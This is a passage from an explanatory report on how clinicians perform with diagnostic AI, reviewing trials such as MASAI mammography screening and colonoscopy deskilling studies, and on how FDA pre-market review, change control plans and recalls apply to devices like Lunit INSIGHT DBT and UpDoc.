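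*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined tissue samples with and without AI. Of 5,264 readings with AI, 9.1% were correct where the same pathologist's unaided reading had been wrong. The software was wrong in only 120 of the readings with AI (2.3%). Software this accurate can help even if pathologists accept most of its errors, but 120 readings are a limited test of how well pathologists resist bad advice.

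### Doctors with AI and AI alone

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), and the physicians who used it were right in 82.6%. They did much better than they had without CORA, but worse than if they had copied all of its answers.

Both results depend on what happens when the doctor and the AI disagree. Let a be the number of cases in which only the AI is right at first, and d the number in which only the doctor is. The doctor accepts the AI's right answer in a fraction r of the first group, and keeps their own right answer in a fraction s of the second. If the doctor changes nothing else, then:

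- The doctor with AI beats the doctor alone if r × a > (1 − s) × d.
- The doctor with AI beats the AI alone if s × d > (1 − r) × a.

In the dermatology study, the physicians gained 110 right answers by accepting CORA's advice and lost 17 by accepting its errors, so they were more accurate with CORA than without it. They were less accurate than CORA alone because they answered correctly 31 times when it was wrong but rejected its right answer 61 times. To match CORA while resisting its errors at the same rate, they would have had to accept its right answers about 82% of the time instead of 64%.

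The second test gets harder to pass as AI improves, because there are fewer errors left to fix, so adding even a skilled and careful clinician can lower accuracy.

If a radiologist and the software both react to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests. A radiologist who ignores this overlap will be too confident. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, a person who weighed all the evidence perfectly would never do worse with AI than the person or the AI would alone, but with realistic mistakes in weighing it, a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate. People may also trust the AI too little. In data that the paper analyzes, workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, though its help still raised their accuracy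 by 21 points.

In a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of test with 70 US physicians but changed how they worked with the model, which gave its own assessment and pointed out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician's. Physicians scored 82% to 85% with this system and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's detailed results and 90% according to its abstract. Its score did not differ significantly from the assisted physicians' scores, but the comparison used only 30 AI responses and could have missed a real difference.

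*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested harder questions, based on real requests from general doctors to specialists. The researchers randomly varied which resources 101 US physicians could use, and each physician wrote treatment plans for six cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below the leading models alone. They averaged 1.8 exchanges per conversation with the model and often left out its good recommendations. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's own.

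Part of this gap may come from how Wu and colleagues scored the plans. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. A doctor who writes a short plan but would discuss side effects with the patient anyway loses points that a wordier model gets. Brevity is less likely to explain the whole gap, since the instructions asked for complete plans.

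Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalyzed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible cases of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They scored each probability estimate by how close it was to the truth. In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored better on average than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. The gains over unaided clinicians were much larger for melanoma than for chest X-rays, where some were small enough to be due to chance.

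For rare diseases, physicians can do far better with an AI system than without it, but still succeed less than half as often as the system alone. *RareLens* (2026) reports that an AI system handled 21.3% of cases successfully from start to finish, compared with 10.0% for physicians who used it and 0.8% for physicians who didn't.

Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, mostly find the same order. They often report Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, which measure how much individual results vary. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers many fields besides medicine, found that people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). In studies that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) found that physicians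 using language models had a smaller advantage over unassisted physicians (g = 0.20 across 15 studies).

An earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), as reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), found that when people were better than the AI, the two together did better than people alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Doctors' review is therefore most likely to lower accuracy when a hospital buys software because it outperforms them.

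In some studies, however, people and models together were more accurate than either alone. The trial described in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found this for students using a language model. *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx*, a UCSF CODEX commentary on diagnostic research, describes a study that found it for combined diagnoses from a clinician and a model. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians with AI do not always outperform AI alone, and they call the evidence preliminary.

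These experiments undermine the assumption that a doctor's final say automatically makes a good output safer, but they don't show that a hospital should remove its doctors. In most of the experiments, somebody had already questioned and examined the patient, ordered the tests and written down the results, so the AI alone was answering a well-prepared question. Doctors also have to notice when a patient is confused or hiding something, and they remain useful if the software receives the wrong record.

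### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that software and clinicians can work well together comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI.

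In the AI group, the software helped radiologists find suspicious areas. A radiologist still read every mammogram, but the software's assessment determined which ones got a second reader. Sánchez reports that this cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
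| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarizes. Because specificity was identical, healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm with AI.

The number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, is an important check on the software. If the software had often sent women with cancer to a single radiologist who then missed the disease, many of those cancers should have surfaced later as interval cancers. The AI group had slightly fewer interval cancers. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of showing that the rate was not substantially worse.

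Sensitivity in this trial is the share of these cancers that screening found, so for the AI group it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. The increase came mostly from the 1.4 additional cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, and only slightly from the drop in interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding and treating such a cancer is called overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer, so the AI's effect on both is unknown.

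MASAI also didn't measure how often radiologists rejected the software's mistakes. It compared two complete screening procedures, and the software could have helped by marking tumors, by directing second readers to the right images, or both. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so a clinic there could not expect to save as much work by dropping second readings.

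Randomized trials of software that points out possible polyps during colonoscopy have also had good results. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In a trial with 685 patients, the software raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, according to Sánchez. Another trial, with 1,058 patients, found an increase from 20.3% to 29.1%. Much of the benefit in the smaller trial came from finding small adenomas, and neither trial measured cancers or deaths.

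A doctor can check a spot marked by colonoscopy software immediately by looking at it more closely, which is easier than checking a rare diagnosis proposed by a language model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. This may partly explain why assistance has worked better in detection tasks than in open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez draws a similar contrast, but excluded preprints and relied on the Goh trial alone for open-ended diagnosis. Everett and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found gains that make the contrast less sharp.

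### Doctors who have become used to the software

A doctor who relies on software for months may become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centers that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They studied 1,443 patients examined without AI, comparing examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

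The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study can't show that AI caused the drop in adenoma detection. It was observational and didn't compare these centers with similar ones that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Doctors examining many more patients may be more tired or hurried and therefore miss more adenomas.

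A study could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some doctors to work with AI for several months, then testing all the doctors without it. In October 2026, Sánchez still cited only the Polish study as evidence for this loss of skill in colonoscopy. But Sánchez selected studies by judgment and did not try to find them all, so others may exist.

If the effect is real, a clinic that uses AI for every colonoscopy might still find more adenomas than before, since the gains with AI in the randomized trials were larger than the Polish drop. But its doctors would find fewer than before when the software broke down or when they moved to a clinic without it. The loss of skill would also weaken clinician oversight over time, because doctors must be able to notice on their own what the software missed.

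### Training, explanations and other remedies

There is little evidence that training helps clinicians catch the software's mistakes. The physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial had all taken a course that covered the weaknesses of language models, and flawed advice still misled them. But the trial had no untrained group, and physicians without the course might have done even worse.

Explanations have had mixed results, partly because the word covers several different things. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats in a randomized experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and images. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of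 five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| GPT-4's output | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. For the list of five, the last column shows how often radiologists chose the first diagnosis when it was wrong.

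Radiologists appeared to do best with step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4 was also right more often in that format, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the single diagnosis. The advantage disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but it remained when they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right. The reasoning may have helped the radiologists judge the output, or they may have received better advice. The last column gives little sign that the reasoning helped them reject errors, since radiologists who saw a single diagnosis followed wrong advice about as often.

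In this experiment, radiologists who saw a list of diagnoses were more likely to accept a wrong first choice than radiologists who saw only one diagnosis. This result raises doubts about the FDA's 2022 rule against single recommendations. The two formats were wrong on somewhat different cases, so the list may not explain the whole difference, but it clearly wasn't a reliable safeguard.

Other studies also give little support for explanations. In the melanoma data that Khosravi and Huo reanalyzed, clinicians gained slightly less from AI with explanations than from AI without them. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that step-by-step reasoning did not undo the harm from biased answers.

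**Confidence displays** have better experimental support, though so far from one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a numerical rating with a traffic-light color for each recommendation. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the judgments of three other language models.

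The physicians with the display scored 7.6 points higher, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small. The trial also can't show which part of the display helped. The traffic light can warn of an error only if the other models detect it. If all four models learned the same mistake from similar training data, a physician might see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis and trust the diagnosis more than they would without the light.

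Judging a case before seeing the AI's assessment should, in theory, protect a doctor's opinion from the software's influence, but the evidence that it makes the final decision more accurate is weak. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned physicians either to see the AI's assessment from the start or to write down their own first. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% overall and the others scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 52 clinical studies and also found a greater benefit when clinicians reviewed the case and the AI's output together. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports substantial improvement with either order.

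These results measure average accuracy with AI that is usually right, so being influenced by it tends to help. They do not show which order is better when the AI is wrong. The dermatology study suggests that judging first offers only partial protection. All of its physicians committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, but those who were right at first still switched to 17 of the 48 wrong answers they saw.

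A physician's opinion can also influence the software's. In Everett's trial, physicians who judged the case before consulting the AI pasted their answers into the system together with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. A physician may then mistake the AI's agreement for independent confirmation. Developers can avoid this by having the software finish its assessment before it receives the physician's.

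Mock jurors were more lenient toward radiologists who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result, so the legal case for judging first is currently stronger than the medical one. Judging first also lets a hospital record the doctor's first answer, the software's output and the final decision. By comparing all three with the patient's confirmed diagnosis, the hospital can count how many errors its doctors corrected and how many they added, which it can't do from final decisions alone.

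## What FDA pre-market review tests

To sell image-reading software in the United States, a company must show the FDA how accurate the software is and, in some cases, how well doctors perform when they use it. Lunit INSIGHT DBT, from the South Korean company Lunit, is a fairly typical example. It looks for breast cancer in digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT), a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin image slices instead of one flat picture. In March the FDA (2026) cleared version 1.2 through the 510(k) route, about four months after Lunit applied. The agency published its letter with a summary that Lunit wrote, so the results below are the company's own account.

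### One product's path through a 510(k)

Lunit first had to state its software's intended use. The software outlines suspicious areas and scores how likely each is to be cancer, and a physician looks at these results while reading the images. Lunit states that the software does not replace the physician's complete review. This wording limits what the company has to prove, since software that replaced the radiologist would have a different intended use.

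Lunit chose an earlier version of the product, version 1.1, as its predicate. The new version also reads images from Siemens and Fujifilm machines, offers clinics two more score thresholds, and compares a woman's current images with earlier ones. Lunit argued that none of this changed the intended use or raised new questions of safety. A predicate can be much less similar than this. Under FDA draft guidance (2025), a device with AI can be substantially equivalent to one without it if the intended use is the same and the AI does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

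On January 7, 2025, the FDA issued that draft, which recommends what makers of AI devices should submit. A June 2026 briefing by the Congressional Research Service mentions final FDA guidance on change control plans and cybersecurity but none on this subject, so the document was apparently still a draft then. Like the draft, a final version would not bind makers.

Lunit's product also has to meet special controls, because FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* (2025) placed this type of software in class II on that condition. The rule for software that only detects abnormalities gives an idea of what such controls involve. It requires makers to provide a hazard analysis, pass/fail criteria, and tests showing that the software meaningfully improves detection, according to AGORA's *21 CFR § 892.2070 ("Medical image analyzer")*, an entry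 in a database of AI regulations.

A third rule, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, covers software that helps diagnose suspicious lesions. Under its description of the device type, the clinical user makes the decisions about diagnosis and care. The FDA therefore assumes clinician oversight from the start, and only a study with clinicians can test that assumption.

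Lunit tested version 1.2 on 3,277 DBT exams from US facilities, none of which it had used to develop the algorithm. To set the reference standard, the answers Lunit would treat as correct, two or three experienced breast radiologists reviewed each exam with the patient's medical reports, including laboratory reports on the tissue if a biopsy had confirmed cancer. They decided whether the exam showed cancer and marked where the tumor was, and the most experienced radiologist made the final decision. This method works well for cancers that someone has already found. But if a woman's cancer was still undiagnosed, the radiologists might have labeled her exam normal, and a miss by the software would then have counted as a correct result.

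The main test measured the software alone. The software's AUC was 0.939 (95% confidence interval 0.930 to 0.947), and Lunit's target was a lower limit above 0.903. Lunit also reports sensitivity and specificity at three thresholds. The last two columns below apply these percentages to 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers flagged (of 50) | Women without cancer flagged (of 9,950) |
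|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 91.1% | 77.6% | 46 | 2,227 |
| 0.3 | 88.4% | 83.7% | 44 | 1,624 |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 93.4% | 41 | 653 |

A real clinic would get somewhat different numbers because Lunit chose exams to cover a range of patients and cancers rather than to match an ordinary week of screening. Still, Lunit lets the user choose the threshold, and that choice changes the number of false alarms more than threefold.

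In 2023, Lunit used the same minimum of 0.903 for the first version, which scored 0.928 on 2,202 exams, according to Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT DBT*, an entry in a database of FDA clearances. A new version could therefore score lower than the first and still pass. Version 1.2 scored higher, but on a different set of exams, and Lunit's summary reports no test of both versions on the same images.

### Testing the radiologist with the software

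To test the clinician as well, a maker needs a reader study, in which radiologists interpret the same cases with and without the software. According to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, regulators often expect a "fully crossed" design, in which every radiologist reads every case. This prevents the results of a few unusually good readers or easy cases from being mistaken for an effect of the software.

The maker of MammoScreen 3, a mammography product the FDA cleared in August 2024, had 23 radiologists read 240 cases. With the software, their sensitivity was 8.6 percentage points higher and their specificity 2.1 points higher, according to Innolitics' *MammoScreen® (3)*. This means they found more of the cancers while calling back fewer women who did not have cancer.

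A reader study's result reflects both the harm from the software's wrong marks and the benefit of its right ones, so it is better evidence of how the product performs in use than a test of the software alone. But an average improvement in radiologists' performance doesn't show how often they followed a wrong mark.

For version 1.2, Lunit compared its software alone with 15 radiologists who read 258 cases without it. The software's AUC was 0.943, and the radiologists' average was 0.898. At the highest threshold, the software had about the same sensitivity as the radiologists (86.2% vs. 85.4%) and a much higher specificity (95.9% vs. 77.3%). The summary for this version does not report a new reader study, although Lunit's first clearance included one.

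The result is impressive, but the comparison had limitations. The set contained only 65 cancers, so the comparison could have missed a real difference in sensitivity. A quarter of the cases were cancers, far more than in screening, which may have made the radiologists more likely to suspect cancer. The comparison also didn't test a radiologist using the software, which is the use the FDA cleared. If radiologists overrule many of the software's correct results, as physicians did in several of the experiments above, much of its advantage will disappear.

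DeepHealth also relied on tests of the software alone for an update to its mammography product, Saige-Dx. The product's first clearance included a reader study, according to Innolitics. In June the FDA (2026) cleared a version that adds support for Siemens images and comparisons with a woman's earlier exams. DeepHealth tested the Siemens change on 2,425 mammograms and the comparison feature on 684 patients. Its summary reports that both tests met their targets but omits the accuracy figures.

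An update may not need a new reader study if it hardly changes what the radiologist sees. How small that change must be is less clear for software that combines detection with diagnosis, because FDA guidance on clinical studies of detection software excludes such products.

Usability testing also involves users, but it checks whether they can operate the product safely. A radiologist might pass by finding the right score and matching it to the right breast, yet still believe the score when it is wrong. Lunit says it followed an international usability standard but gives no results from user tests. Labeling includes instructions for clinicians, such as the Saige-Dx warning that physicians should not base decisions solely on its analysis. The FDA reviews such warnings, but that review does not show whether physicians follow them.

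During the review, the FDA can ask for more information. DeepHealth's submission number dates from 2025, but the clearance letter refers to material the agency received in May 2026, so the company probably had to add to its submission. The published documents do not include the FDA's questions, so outsiders can't tell which weaknesses the reviewers noticed or what the company changed in response. They see only the decision, which for both Lunit and DeepHealth was that the new version is substantially equivalent to the old one.

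### Equivalence and benefit to patients

Mammography software benefits a woman only if it marks a tumor the radiologist would have missed, the radiologist acts on the mark, and treating the tumor earlier helps her more than waiting would have. Tests of the software alone measure whether it marks tumors, and reader studies measure how radiologists respond to the marks under artificial conditions. A 510(k) does not normally require evidence that patients live longer or need less treatment. Even the large Swedish MASAI trial, which counted interval cancers, did not measure deaths.

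Equivalence to a predicate also doesn't show that a new product helps patients much, because the older product may have barely helped them.

The FDA can require more when a product has no suitable predicate. In a De Novo review, it identifies the risks of the new device type and writes special controls for it. LumineticsCore went through De Novo review, with a clinical trial, because no earlier device diagnosed eye disease from photographs by itself.

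PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* (2026) summarizes the controls for another type of software, radiology software that uses machine learning to take measurements from images and has a plan for future updates. Makers must test the software on independent data, and the label must report its performance with confidence intervals and describe situations in which it may fail. Later products of the same type must meet the same controls.

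One mammography product, PowerLook Tomo Detection, went through pre-market approval. It marks suspicious spots in digital breast tomosynthesis images, with at most five marks per stack. Radiologists who tried prototypes thought more than five could be distracting, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*. Ridley reports in *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* that the FDA later moved software that detects breast cancer on mammograms, along with some software for lung and dental X-rays, into class II. This kind of product once needed approval but can now qualify for clearance if it meets special controls.

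### Updates that the FDA authorizes in advance

Lunit and DeepHealth each filed a new 510(k) for updates that included support for Siemens machines. With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer can make some changes without a new filing. The plan describes the change, the tests the new version must undergo, and the results it must achieve before release. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025.

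ArteraAI Breast, which analyzes digital images of tissue to predict the course of a patient's cancer, has such a plan. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product, the plan covers additional file formats and scanners that the FDA has already cleared. If the product passes the planned tests with a new scanner, Artera can release the update without another submission.

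A plan can also cover changes to the model itself. For example, a mammography company could plan to retrain its model on more images from the same machines and release the new version only if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell on a fixed test set.

Changing a device's purpose can require a new FDA review. In July the FDA (2026) cleared Koios DS 3.8, which helps trained physicians assess breast and thyroid lumps on ultrasound, together with a PCCP. The clearance letter says that Koios needs a new 510(k) if it departs from the plan in a way that makes a major change to the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If Koios turned the software into an app that told patients whether a lump was cancer, it would have to go back to the FDA even if it didn't change the algorithm.

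The tests in the plan matter as much as the list of changes. A plan that tested only average performance would allow an update like the one to Transpara in the Norwegian study, which performed better overall but gave some cancers lower scores. A stricter plan could also limit how many cancers the new version may miss that the previous version detected.

### UpDoc's fixed dosing rules

UpDoc is software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Its maker, UpDoc (2026), announced in June that it had clearance for the first software device that uses patient-facing large language models. A government spokesperson later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device with generative AI.

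FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc (K253281) supports the spokesperson's account of the medical function. It describes a product that calculates insulin instructions from a plan set by a health care provider. It mentions a "Conversation Service" but not generative AI or a language model. The FDA therefore authorized a dose calculator with a conversational interface, and the summary does not show that it authorized generative AI to choose a treatment.

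The company may still use a language model to run the conversation. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cites 2024 press coverage saying that the company's technology included GPT-4 and other models. Despite its title, the article says the June announcement could refer to either this clearance or a newer one. The FDA also has no settled general policy. In November, Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported that the agency was still planning to develop one.

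The clearance letter and company summary, which the FDA (2025) published, show how the product keeps the conversation separate from the dosing:

1. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose, and the rules for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, insulin taken, meals and symptoms by typing or speaking. A connected meter can also send the readings.
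3. A separate part of the software applies the clinician's rules to this information.
4. The patient receives the next dose, or an instruction such as to eat something sweet or contact the clinician.

Suppose a patient takes 20 units and has high morning readings. Unless the clinician has set a different limit, the software can't change the dose by more than 20%, so it can recommend at most 24 units. The clinician also sets how soon the dose can increase again, usually after 3 to 10 days. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

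The clinician sets the dosing rules but does not approve each dose. This is reasonable because the dosing is deterministic. The same inputs always produce the same instruction, so the company can test the calculation thoroughly. A generative model that wrote its own dosing advice would be much harder to test, and the FDA has suggested competency assessments for such products.

The conversation is the weaker part of the software because it can introduce errors that the rules don't catch. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150, it will apply its rules correctly to a wrong reading. Innolitics also considers this more dangerous than an invented dose. The 20% limit reduces the harm, but several wrong readings in a row could still raise the dose too far.

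The FDA's documents contain no figure for how often the conversation service records a wrong value. UpDoc submitted software tests, cybersecurity tests, and studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks, but no clinical studies. Innolitics traces the product to a Stanford randomized trial of a voice-based insulin assistant. That trial ended in December 2022, more than a year before the company publicly described using language models, so it can't show how well those models record what patients say.

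UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator that patients operate by keypad. The FDA accepted that the voice and chat features raised no new safety issues. It classified UpDoc under a regulation titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which also covers calculators for drug doses. Innolitics notes that the regulation has no detailed list of special controls like those for newer types of AI software. UpDoc, which gives patients instructions on how much insulin to inject, therefore came under less specific rules than software that marks mammograms for a radiologist.

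UpDoc also has a PCCP. Without a new submission, the company can add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, support new insulin products, raise the maximum dose a clinician can set, and add mealtime insulin calculations. Every update must pass all the planned tests and keep the dosing deterministic. Letting a language model choose the dose would break that condition and require a new submission.

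### What review catches and what it misses

Pre-market review is good at finding problems that show up in planned tests, such as low overall accuracy or a mistake in a dose calculation. It also requires a company to state what the product is for and who should use it. But a test on stored images can't show how radiologists will behave after a year with the software, or how it will perform in a hospital with different machines. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review that found AI with strong pre-market clinical data "frequently" does worse in varied real-world settings.

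The public summaries can also leave out problems that the tests might have revealed. Lunit lists how many exams came from each of four machine manufacturers but does not give the software's accuracy for each manufacturer. A hospital would want those figures because another product did much worse on one manufacturer's machine in the Swiss study above. Lunit's figures also imply that it had no ethnicity data for more than 60% of the exams.

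DeepHealth gives a fuller breakdown. Black women made up 31% of the patients in its Siemens study and 11% in its study of earlier exams. The company says performance followed similar trends across groups, but it doesn't publish the figures either. The FDA may have seen them, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the product can't see them. The earlier finding that 631 of 691 AI devices had no reported bias assessment suggests that such gaps are common.

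Recalls offer some evidence of what goes wrong after clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) reports 182 recalls among 950 AI devices, involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function caused 44. Companies began 79 of the 182 recalls within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

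Lee and colleagues also checked whether the FDA's summaries reported any clinical validation, meaning a test on past patient data or a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. For example, if 3% of devices with reported validation were recalled, about 8% of those without it would be.

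This does not prove that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls. A company might have done a study that the summary left out, and devices without validation may differ in other ways. Company type was more strongly associated with recalls than validation was. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Another possible explanation is that these companies sell more products and have more staff to investigate complaints. The Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

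The study that found adverse-event reports for 52 of 903 AI devices also found that companies had recalled 43 of the 903 (4.8%), half of them within about 15 months of authorization. Devices with no information on clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as devices with published studies, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, meaning no difference. Both studies drew on the FDA's list of AI devices up to 2024, so they are not independent. Together they make a link between missing evidence and recalls plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

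A low recall rate would not show that review works. Like adverse-event reports, recalls depend on someone noticing a problem, and a higher number may only reflect closer monitoring. A count of recalled devices also does not show how many patients each device affected or whether anyone was hurt.

Recall lists also don't show the main benefit of review, which is that the FDA keeps some dangerous products off the market and makes companies fix others first. To judge how well review predicts safety, researchers would have to compare the accuracy makers reported before clearance with the same products' accuracy in ordinary hospitals, including products that were never recalled. ECRI's new monitoring project could provide some of that data.

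## Proposals to change pre-market review, and the case for leaving it alone

The FDA can exempt a type of class II device from 510(k) review if it decides that review is not necessary to assure the device's safety and effectiveness. The maker of an exempt device still has to register it, run a quality system and meet any special controls, but can start selling it without waiting for FDA clearance. Two proposals since 2021 would have extended this exemption to much of the software that reads medical images, but both failed. The FDA has since begun to ask whether generative AI needs a different kind of review.

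### The 2021 proposal

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA relaxed its review requirements for many devices so that hospitals could get equipment faster. On January 15, 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), moved to make some of these waivers permanent. HHS's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* immediately exempted seven types of medical glove from review and proposed exempting 84 other types of device.

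HHS argued that review is expensive and keeps competitors out. It cited a 2010 survey in which companies put the average cost of bringing a 510(k) device to market at $31 million, including $24 million for FDA-related work. HHS acknowledged that the respondents were probably developing unusually innovative products, but it thought that even a tenth of that cost would be a burden. HHS saw no justification for review if it did not make patients safer.

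HHS counted the reports from November 2010 to November 2020 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse events. It found none for 35 of the 184 device types it examined. The 35 included software for finding tumors on lung scans, software that helps diagnose suspicious lesions, and triage software, which alerts radiologists to urgent scans. HHS concluded that pre-market review of such products was no longer necessary.

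HHS and the FDA withdrew the proposal on April 16, 2021, under the Biden administration. Their notice, the Federal Register's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), lists many mistakes in the proposal. For 50 device types, HHS had relied on the absence of reported deaths and ignored injuries and malfunctions. One of these types had 73 reports, 52 of them about injuries. HHS had also matched some products with the wrong regulations, so readers could not always tell which devices it meant to exempt. The proposal's list of devices included a home ventilator. The two agencies found no evidence that HHS had consulted or even told the FDA before publishing the proposal.

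The more basic problem was using MAUDE to measure safety. A device type may have no reports because few hospitals use it or because nobody reports its failures. The database also contains little evidence about whether a device works, because errors like those of the mammography software in the Swiss study rarely lead to a report.

HHS had also treated the pandemic as a test of what happens without review. But for many of the devices, the FDA had waived review only for limited changes to products it had already cleared. The absence of new reports was therefore weak evidence about what would happen if companies could sell new products without review.

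HHS had skipped the FDA's usual test for exemptions as well. Since 1998 the agency has generally considered four factors:

1. The device type has no significant history of false claims or of risks that come with its design.
2. The characteristics it needs to work safely and effectively are well established.
3. Users can readily detect changes that affect safety before they cause harm, or such changes would not materially increase the risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment.
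4. Changes are unlikely to move the device into a different risk class.

The third factor matters most for software that a clinician oversees. If radiologists could reliably tell when a new product was performing badly, the FDA would have less need to test it first.

### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA for a narrower exemption. The Federal Register (2025) notice of the petition lists four types of radiology software and the earlier clearance a company would need for each:

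| Software | What it does | Earlier clearance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks suspicious areas on an image | One for detection, diagnosis or both |
| Diagnosis | Assesses a suspicious area that the radiologist has selected | One for detection, diagnosis or both |
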